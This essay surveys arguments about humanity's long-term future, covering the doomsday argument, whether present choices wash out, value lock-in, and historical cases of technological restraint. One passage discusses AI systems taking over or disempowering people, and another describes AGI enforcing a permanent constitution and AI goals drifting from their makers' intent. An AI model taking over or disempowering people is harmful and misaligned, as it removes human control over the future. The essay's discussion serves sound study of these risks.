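The other general argument doesn't rely on astronomical observation. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it, most fully in *The End of the World* (1996). Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random person from everyone who will ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion if the total is 200 billion. So if you had put the chance of the smaller total at 1%, you should now raise it to 91%.

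Many philosophers reject the argument, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. One objection is that it isn't obvious why you should treat yourself as a random human, rather than a random primate or a random person who has heard of the argument. Another is that you are more likely to exist if there are more people. Accounting for this gives the larger total a thousandfold advantage that exactly cancels its disadvantage, so the probability returns to 1%. Critics of this reply point out that it would also make us nearly certain, without looking, that the universe contains an enormous number of people.

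*Universal Doomsday* (2013) presents a milder version of the doomsday argument, based on the fraction of civilisations that last. If there is one threat, and we have no idea what fraction of civilisations survive it, we start with a 50% chance of lasting. Suppose long-lived civilisations have a million times as many people as short-lived ones. The traditional argument then lowers our chance to about one in a million, and the milder version lowers it to about 7%. The chance drops quickly as the number of threats increases. But the model starts by assuming even odds of surviving each threat, so merely describing one threat as two would make survival look half as likely, which is a good reason not to treat its figures as a forecast.

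Leslie accepted the doomsday argument and still thought that effort could change the odds. The argument magnifies whatever risk you already believed in, so anything that reduces that risk also reduces the result. If people's precautions cut the initial chance of the smaller total number of people from 1% to 0.1%, the argument raises it to 50% instead of 91%. Leslie also thought the argument was weaker if the future is not yet determined, because there would be no fact about how many people will ever live. He estimated that humanity had perhaps a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries, and he hoped that taking the danger seriously would improve it.

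## Whether the effects of present choices last

Leslie was thinking about the next five centuries, but the Earth could stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Over periods that long, it is less obvious that anything people decide now will still matter.

### The washing-out objection

The effects of most decisions fade. If a town builds a bridge in the wrong place, its residents live with it for eighty years and then replace it. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) defines the effects of an action as "washed out" by a certain date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of anything after that date. Sceptics argue that the effects of nearly everything people do wash out within a few centuries, so the distant future doesn't depend on those actions.

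In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney distinguishes two possible reasons for this. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future.) Perhaps nothing we could do would make a large and lasting difference, even if we knew the exact chances of every result, or perhaps some acts would, but we can't tell which. Tarsney finds the second much more plausible, because someone who knew all the chances could write a book of instructions for a few key people, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

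The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

Extinction is the usual exception to the idea that the effects of present choices fade. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The ball keeps rolling while it is on the grass, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole. If humanity dies out now, it will still be extinct in a thousand years, and we can know this without predicting the politics in between. If extinction were the only hole, people who care about the distant future should try to prevent it and leave everything else to later generations.

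### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula for how much value a decision adds through its effect on one feature of the world, such as a law or a custom:

added value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts if the decision goes ahead. Contingency is the share of that time due to the decision, so it is narrower here than the difference between the best and worst feasible courses. Significance is the feature's average value per unit of time during the time the decision adds.

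Their example covers four periods. Suppose the feature is a law that would do good worth 1 in the first period, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Without a campaign, the law would be in force only in the second and third periods. The campaign gets it passed one period earlier and keeps it in force one period longer. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The campaign therefore adds 4.5 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same as the sum of the values for the first and fourth periods.

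A campaign for a law can therefore have no lasting effect, either because the law doesn't last or because it would soon have passed anyway. An effect can also last without mattering. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it would probably still be in a million years but would have almost no significance.

When the outcome is uncertain, the formula uses expected durations. Suppose humanity will last another million years on average if it survives this century, and a treaty raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Expected persistence with the treaty is 900,000 years, and the treaty accounts for 100,000 of them, so contingency is one-ninth.

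### Whether another civilisation would replace us

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series published by the research group Forethought, argues that extinction is less special than it looks. If people died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at about 50%. Taking both figures as exactly 50%, the chance that nobody ever replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect which civilisation occupies our part of the universe, rather than whether any does.

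How much this lowers the value of preventing extinction depends on how good the replacement would be. If the replacement would be worth q times as much as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth (1 − 0.75q) times what it would be worth if there were no replacement.

| Value of a replacement compared with human civilisation | Value of preventing extinction compared with the case of no replacement |
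|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Half as much | 62.5% |
| The same | 25% |
| One and a half times as much | −12.5% |

Someone who thinks the quality of the distant future is unpredictable should probably choose the third row, because they have no reason to expect the other civilisation to be better or worse. That is a large reduction, but it may not change what people should do. Greaves and her co-authors cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. With 100 trillion expected future people, the system would save 50 million lives on average, at $400 each. On the third row's assumptions, the cost per life rises to $1,600, still less than the roughly £2,500 they cite for the best short-term charities.

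Both of MacAskill's probabilities are guesses, and they may be too high. He warns that whatever kills humanity could well make the Earth less habitable for everything else. The 50% chance of alien settlers is hard to reconcile with Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's finding that we may well be alone in the observable universe, although aliens could still arise later. One of the papers MacAskill cites for the 50% figure assumes that you are more likely to exist if there are more observers, which is the disputed assumption that cancels the doomsday argument.

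Even if he is right, humanity's survival depends just as much on human choices. A civilisation built by another species in a hundred million years would not help the eight billion people alive now.

An AI takeover raises a similar problem sooner, because AI systems that killed or disempowered people would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the distant future therefore has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill thinks most readers will believe this, but notes that it is a judgement about the quality of the future, which we can't predict if the washing-out objection is right. If we can make that judgement, he sees no strong reason why we can't also judge whether it would be better for the United States or China to dominate the world. A sceptic could reply that human civilisations would resemble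 one another much more than any would resemble an AI civilisation. MacAskill answers that human futures could still differ enormously in value.

### How values could become permanent

MacAskill's main claim is that present choices can have lasting effects other than causing or preventing extinction. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened if history had gone differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

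MacAskill calls large effects of this kind lock-in, using the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. Extinction fits this definition, as would Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's choice transition. Ord had described lock-in as making key features of the future almost impossible to change. That description leaves out a dictator who could change his mind at any time but never will, which MacAskill considers a central case.

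History seems to count against MacAskill, because no regime or moral code has stayed fixed for long. The Third Reich was supposed to last a thousand years and lasted twelve. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's gods with one and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but Egyptians demolished many of them after he died. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles. The analogy shows only that past change is compatible with future stability, so his case depends on whether new technology would remove the causes of change.

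His most developed example is a constitution enforced by AGI. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, put the AGI in charge of military and police robots, and store copies of the AGI in many places. It could also reload the original AGI periodically to check that newer systems still interpret the text the same way. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what they meant. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on far fewer supporters.

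Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if he hadn't aged. So immortality would do little for a ruler who couldn't also prevent coups and revolutions.

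Leaders could prevent those by choosing what their successors and subjects want. Parents already try to shape what their children want, with limited success. But engineers might be able to set the preferences of AI systems exactly, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictatorship that did this to its citizens would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely approve of it. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence and add a desire never to undo the change.

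Other developments would remove the shocks that have overthrown regimes in the past. If one group controlled the world, no foreign army could invade. If people had invented nearly everything possible, no new technology, such as a weapon or the printing press, would upset the balance of power. And if defence became much easier than attack, each group could keep what it started with. MacAskill thinks star systems would more likely than not be this easy to defend, since a defender would see an attack coming from light years away and could surround the system with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships. The first group to settle a star system might then hold it indefinitely, although ideas could still spread between systems.

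### How much this century could settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future is worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. The variance is 100² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500. If events this century will change the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, the variance afterwards will be 100² × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 1,660, a third lower. On this estimate, the century's events would matter a great deal, but most of the uncertainty about the future's value would remain.

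The figure is MacAskill's judgement, not a calculation from separate probabilities. He starts from forecasts on the website Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. A country with a small lead could then quickly become far stronger than its rivals, and its leaders would have the means and the motive to stay in power. He supports the claim about motives with a long list of purges, from the crusade against the Cathars to Pol Pot's. Those cases show that rulers often want to keep power permanently, but they are little evidence of whether rulers could do so.

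He also argues that leaders wouldn't need the technology for permanent rule straight away. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods, it would have a 12% chance of lasting 20 periods, or about ten million years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. Even so, a bad government could do great harm in that time. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, a government would need its risk of falling to shrink quickly enough from one period to the next, as in the survival formula for humanity. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have an 81% chance of never falling.

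If MacAskill is right about how good the future could be, improving the future after survival could add much more value than ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future after survival will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best future. Making sure that survivors reach the best future would add 80% × 90% = 72%. But he admits that it is less clear how anyone could do this, which he considers the strongest argument against his view.

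### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney models the possibility that something eventually cancels the difference people make now. Suppose a grant today saves humanity from extinction. If a war kills everyone 20,000 years later, the grant makes no difference after that. The grant also stops making a difference once a new civilisation would have replaced humanity if humanity had died out. If cancelling events come at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

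If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, the long-run value of the grant is roughly

p × v / r

where p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years, and v is the value of survival in each year after that. If humanity settles other stars, v grows as it reaches more of them, roughly with the cube of time.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing existential catastrophe with spending it on health programmes in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately sets p very low by assuming that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys two-trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* gives the highest rates of cancelling events at which the grant still does more good than the health programmes.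 The last column shows the average wait for a cancelling event at each rate.

| Assumptions | Highest rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity settles other stars | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, p is at least 1 in 10 billion and each year is worth at least 100 times as much as on Earth today | 0.006 | 170 years |

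Whether the washing-out objection succeeds depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Tarsney considers the limit in the first row to be near the high end of plausible rates, which favours the grant. An Earth-bound civilisation would probably exceed the limit in the second row. The third row shows how much depends on p, and even its figure may be too low. Tarsney cites an estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would make p 1 in 10 million.

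Averaging over all this uncertainty favours the grant even more. In one of Thornley's examples, the grant comes out over a hundred billion times better than the health programmes, almost entirely because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity fills the galaxy with vast numbers of happy simulated minds. Many people distrust reasoning that depends on such tiny probabilities. Someone who ignores these probabilities has to rely on the less certain results in the table.

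Tarsney's model cannot represent lock-in because it keeps r constant, partly for simplicity and partly to make the assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to think r could fall towards zero. If they work, the effects of some present choices would last much longer than Tarsney's model allows.

### Doubts about permanence and the case for convergence

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it feasible to lock in values for millions of years, not that this is likely. They are confident that values could be stored that long, since a computer can correct copying errors, and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that its AI systems would keep the values they started with. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, and a system that keeps learning might change its goals.

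One safeguard is to have many copies vote. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would get it wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But if the same persuasive argument misled all the copies, the vote wouldn't help. An institution could guard against that by banning the kinds of reasoning that might change its values, but this would end progress in philosophy and perhaps in science. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore most confident about millions of years of stability on Earth, which is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments support at least a 20% chance that it is.

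A group that stopped changing might lose to rivals that kept improving, unless it already ruled everyone or had a strong defensive advantage. A central authority also couldn't correct a distant colony in time if the colony's values drifted, because a message traveling at the speed of light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

A different objection is that lock-in would change little, because civilisations would all end up in much the same place. Competition might push every civilisation towards whatever reproduces fastest, or careful moral reflection might lead them all to the same values. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) note in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that if long-term trajectories will be the same either way, that is a reason to focus on improving lives in the near term. Finnveden and colleagues allow that most people might eventually agree about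 what is good if they thought about it long enough, and that institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might all converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right values. This is hard to settle, because nobody has evidence about what people would believe after a million years of reflection. People can converge through reflection only if they survive and keep reflecting, so the prospect of convergence is no reassurance about extinction, or about a dictator who bans philosophy next century. If every intelligent species would reach the same values, a replacement civilisation would be about as good as ours, and preventing extinction would be a quarter as valuable as it otherwise would be.

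### Later generations' power to choose

The mechanisms that would make present choices last would also take choices away from people born later. If a government designed its citizens never to want a revolution, they would still be physically able to revolt, but it would be odd to call revolt a feasible option for them. If the locked-in values were bad enough, the result would be the permanent tyranny that Ord fears.

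A society's values could also become fixed without a tyrant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that people may write their current values into the AI systems that allocate resources, and that the systems may keep applying those values after people's moral views have changed. Every generation so far has held some views that later ones found appalling, and a society that had fixed its values in 1700 might still have slavery.

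Later generations may need some things to be permanent. They can't choose anything if an earlier generation has destroyed civilisation, so a lasting ban on the most destructive weapons might protect more choices than it removed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments, but these would help only if whoever held power at the expiry date let them lapse.

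## Technologies that people delayed or gave up

A ban on a weapon protects later generations only if people can give up a powerful technology permanently. The founders of Mechanize think this is impossible when the technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. Other researchers have searched history for exceptions and found many candidates, though not all of them are genuine.

### Looking for restraint

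*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, describes a sample of technologies that people delayed or gave up. In forum comments, Maas said his working list had about 160 candidates. It included restraint that one country or company chose alone, that several agreed on, or that outsiders imposed. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons might apply to AGI, but called the ratings subjective and said many cases needed much more investigation.

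Some technologies were only delayed. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. People gave up other technologies after planning or starting them. The United States abandoned a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet.

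The largest group of cases concerns nuclear weapons. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, 22 to 29 programmes, or about three-quarters, left no lasting arsenal.

Maas thinks there has been more restraint than the record suggests. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but histories mention weapons that were never built only briefly, if at all. Suppose that governments seriously considered 100 weapons, built 60 and gave up 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the others, they will count restraint in 10 of 70 cases, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%. Maas adds that when people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the government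 would otherwise have raced to finish it.

This bias is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people looking for restraint will count projects that were dropped for mundane reasons. We also can't tell how common restraint is from a list of 160 cases without a matching list of technologies that people could have refused but didn't.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries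 have largely held back from human cloning and the genetic modification of people without much explicit coordination.

Grace also thinks people imagine coordination as grander than it needs to be. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would be odd, and no treaty was needed to bring this about. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force, however weak, as irresistible, and so count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

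### Whether there was anything to resist

The obvious objection is that many of these technologies were useless. Nobody needs self-control to turn down a bad weapon.

Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, had plans for one with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It never got past the design stage. The area a blast flattens grows only with about the two-thirds power of the yield, so a thousand 10-megaton bombs would flatten roughly ten times as much ground as one of Teller's. An air force that already had ordinary hydrogen bombs therefore gave up very little by not building his.

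Radiological weapons, or "death dust", scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. This is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it seems, because the material was awkward to produce and handle, and all three countries had nuclear weapons that did far more damage.

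Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He attributes other cases to political instability or infighting, and finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few. He thinks even the mistaken and petty reasons matter because they show that a technology can fail to arrive for reasons other than physics. This counts against the view that all feasible technology arrives on schedule, but it is weaker evidence on whether people can deliberately refuse a technology when refusing has serious drawbacks.

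The research group AI Impacts looked for cases that meet this harder test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group has investigated three in detail, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

One such technology is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments needed to find out whether it is safe. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately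 infect vaccinated volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that 100,000 to a million people died because they weren't run.

These technologies were clearly worth a great deal, but it's hard to say to whom. A drug company would not have earned much more by selling the same vaccine a month earlier, and no country would collect the trillions of dollars in benefits from a cooler planet. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, since the amount anyone could have earned may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

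The table sorts the main examples by how hard they were to refuse. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

| Technology | Did it work? | Large advantage for whoever used it? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gigaton bomb | Probably would have | No | Smaller hydrogen bombs |
| Radiological weapons | Partly | No | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Human challenge trials | Yes | Large for the public, unclear for companies | Slower trials |
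| Geoengineering | Probably | Large for the world, unclear for one country | Cutting emissions |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Moderate | Fossil fuels, later wind and solar |
| CFCs (once used in fridges and spray cans) | Yes | Moderate | Available within a few years |
| Biological weapons | Yes, in tests | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | An ally's protection, for some states |

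Nuclear weapons are the only technology here that clearly worked and clearly offered a large advantage, so the abandoned nuclear programmes deserve the most weight. Many of the states that stopped had a substitute or came under pressure. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence and gave up their programmes when it insisted. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them, but it dismantled them as the Cold War was ending and its government expected to hand over power.

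None of the great powers that built nuclear weapons has given them up. This supports the founders of Mechanize on one point, since good intentions never overcame competition between the strongest states. But they were too quick to treat the spread of these weapons as proof that limits fail, because a world with nine nuclear states is very different from one with thirty, and probably safer.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

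Japan's rulers supposedly gave up guns after the weapons had already proved effective in battle. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. Commodore Perry ended the country's isolation when he arrived with steamships in 1853. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

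The part about Perry is sound, but the part about guns is mostly a myth. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the myth to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, who claimed that Japan became almost entirely free of guns after 1637. Japanese historians have rejected this claim since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. The villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. One lord confiscated 324 guns after a rebellion in 1637–8, but his successor gave them back.

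The authorities controlled the making, carrying and use of weapons. They restricted gunsmiths and paid some of them stipends, as Dafoe says, and production fell steeply in the late seventeenth century. Peasants registered their guns and used them to hunt and to scare animals off their crops. Villages handled most of the supervision, and one took a man's gun away because it judged him selfish. A 1610 decree threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would shoot at the other. Peasants who took guns to a protest usually fired them only as signals.

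Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, a later European design, but never adopted them widely. They had little reason to, because the Tokugawa had ended more than a century of civil war and the sea kept foreign armies away. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, an essay that still accepts much of the older story, suggests that a proud warrior class objected to being killed by poor people, and warns readers not to imagine an enlightened nation recoiling from carnage.

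Maas's essay lists a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban among its examples, so at least one of his cases needs correcting. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he argues that researchers shouldn't dismiss evidence just because it comes from a premodern society. None of the usual tests of a "real" technological civilisation, such as monuments or closeness to the Industrial Revolution, gives a principled reason to do so. That seems right, so Tokugawa Japan should count as evidence. But Japan neglected a weapon it had little need to improve, and it changed course once foreigners arrived with much better ones, so it isn't a case of a country refusing a decisive weapon while its rivals adopted it.

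This account fits Dafoe's theory of competition better than his own version of the story does. Japan could choose for itself as long as no outside power was able and willing to interfere. A worldwide agreement would have no outsiders to interfere as Perry did, but one of its members might cheat.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. The weapons had not failed in extensive American tests. But his advisers doubted that they added much to a nuclear arsenal, and worried that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weaker countries most. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against America, he would reply with nuclear weapons.

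The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to administer it, but secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop civilian medicines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too.

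In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Matthew Meselson and colleagues were later able to visit, and showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the laboratory was the source. They mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line. By the time the paper appeared, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, had defected to Britain, and President Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed.

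AI Impacts names the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. The programme also complicates Maas's claim about undercounting. In 1985, someone listing technologies that people had given up might well have included Soviet biological weapons. Outsiders can't tell restraint they are unable to check from successful concealment, so some of the other cases on such lists may be false.

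The treaty against biological weapons did some good. The United States destroyed its stockpile, and almost every country now at least says that such weapons are illegitimate, which makes it harder to recruit scientists or buy equipment openly. But the case also shows the risk of assuming that countries will give up a weapon because it offers little advantage. The Americans thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, while the Soviet leadership, which also had nuclear weapons, still thought a huge secret biological programme was worth the money.

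### The Montreal Protocol and the world it avoided

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that industry used in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to cut CFCs by about half and later to phase them out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

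Atmospheric scientists can simulate what would have happened without limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), whereas for most historical decisions we can only guess at the alternative. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues used a computer model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. They ran it forward to 2065, assuming that nobody ever regulated the gases and that production grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

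In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The losses over the poles eventually last all year. Over the tropics, the lower ozone layer holds steady until about 2053 and then collapses within five years, because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the summer level of ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

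Paul Young and colleagues extended this in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021) by adding the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. Without controls on CFCs, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of about 1.7°C from the CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases.

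These are very large effects, though neither study suggests that people would have died out. The studies also exaggerate what the treaty itself achieved, because in their simulations nobody reacts, even when people in cities get sunburned within minutes. Real governments would surely have acted well before 2065, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

A simulation that covers a shorter period avoids most of this problem. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, found that without the protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. Merely delaying the protocol would also have done lasting harm, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

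Conditions were unusually good for phasing out CFCs. Relatively few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so they gained little by refusing to join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected by sampling the air far from the source, which would not have exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and within a year or so emissions had fallen again.

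### Mirror life

CFCs had been on sale for decades before anyone objected to them, but scientists are trying to stop mirror life before anyone makes it. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning by 38 scientists, accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages. The scientists argued that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which largely work by recognising the shapes of molecules. Mirror bacteria might also have few natural predators, and could cause lethal infections in many species if they spread. The group thought that making them would take at least ten years, and recommended that nobody try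 without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of its members had hoped to create mirror cells until they looked into the danger.

Institutions responded fairly quickly, though mostly with meetings and recommendations. Scientists and policymakers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Researchers have found it harder to agree on which earlier steps toward mirror cells to restrict, since some of that work could lead to useful medicines. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reset its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it listed mirror life among the threats and said the world still had no coordinated plan to deal with it.

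This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that restraint works, because no laboratory has been able to make mirror bacteria and chosen not to. Mirror bacteria were also easy to give up. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules for use as drugs without making anything alive, and no company was counting on revenue from the bacteria. It also helped that the decision came early, when few people had built careers on the work.

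Early restraint can also be fragile. Geoengineering research was close to taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with the custom. Within two years, according to AI Impacts, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Researchers in a small field can easily stop work on a technology, but the field's size may also make it possible for one respected member to restart it.

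### What helps restraint last, and how AI compares

In these cases, restraint tends to be easier when few people can produce the technology, when others can see violations, when a substitute does most of the same job, and when using the technology brings little advantage over those who abstain. This pattern was picked out after the fact from a handful of examples, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a law.

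| Technology | Few producers | Visible violations | Substitutes | Weak advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Mirror life | Yes, so far | Partly | For most uses | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Fairly few in 1972, more now | No | For nuclear states | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | For some states | No |
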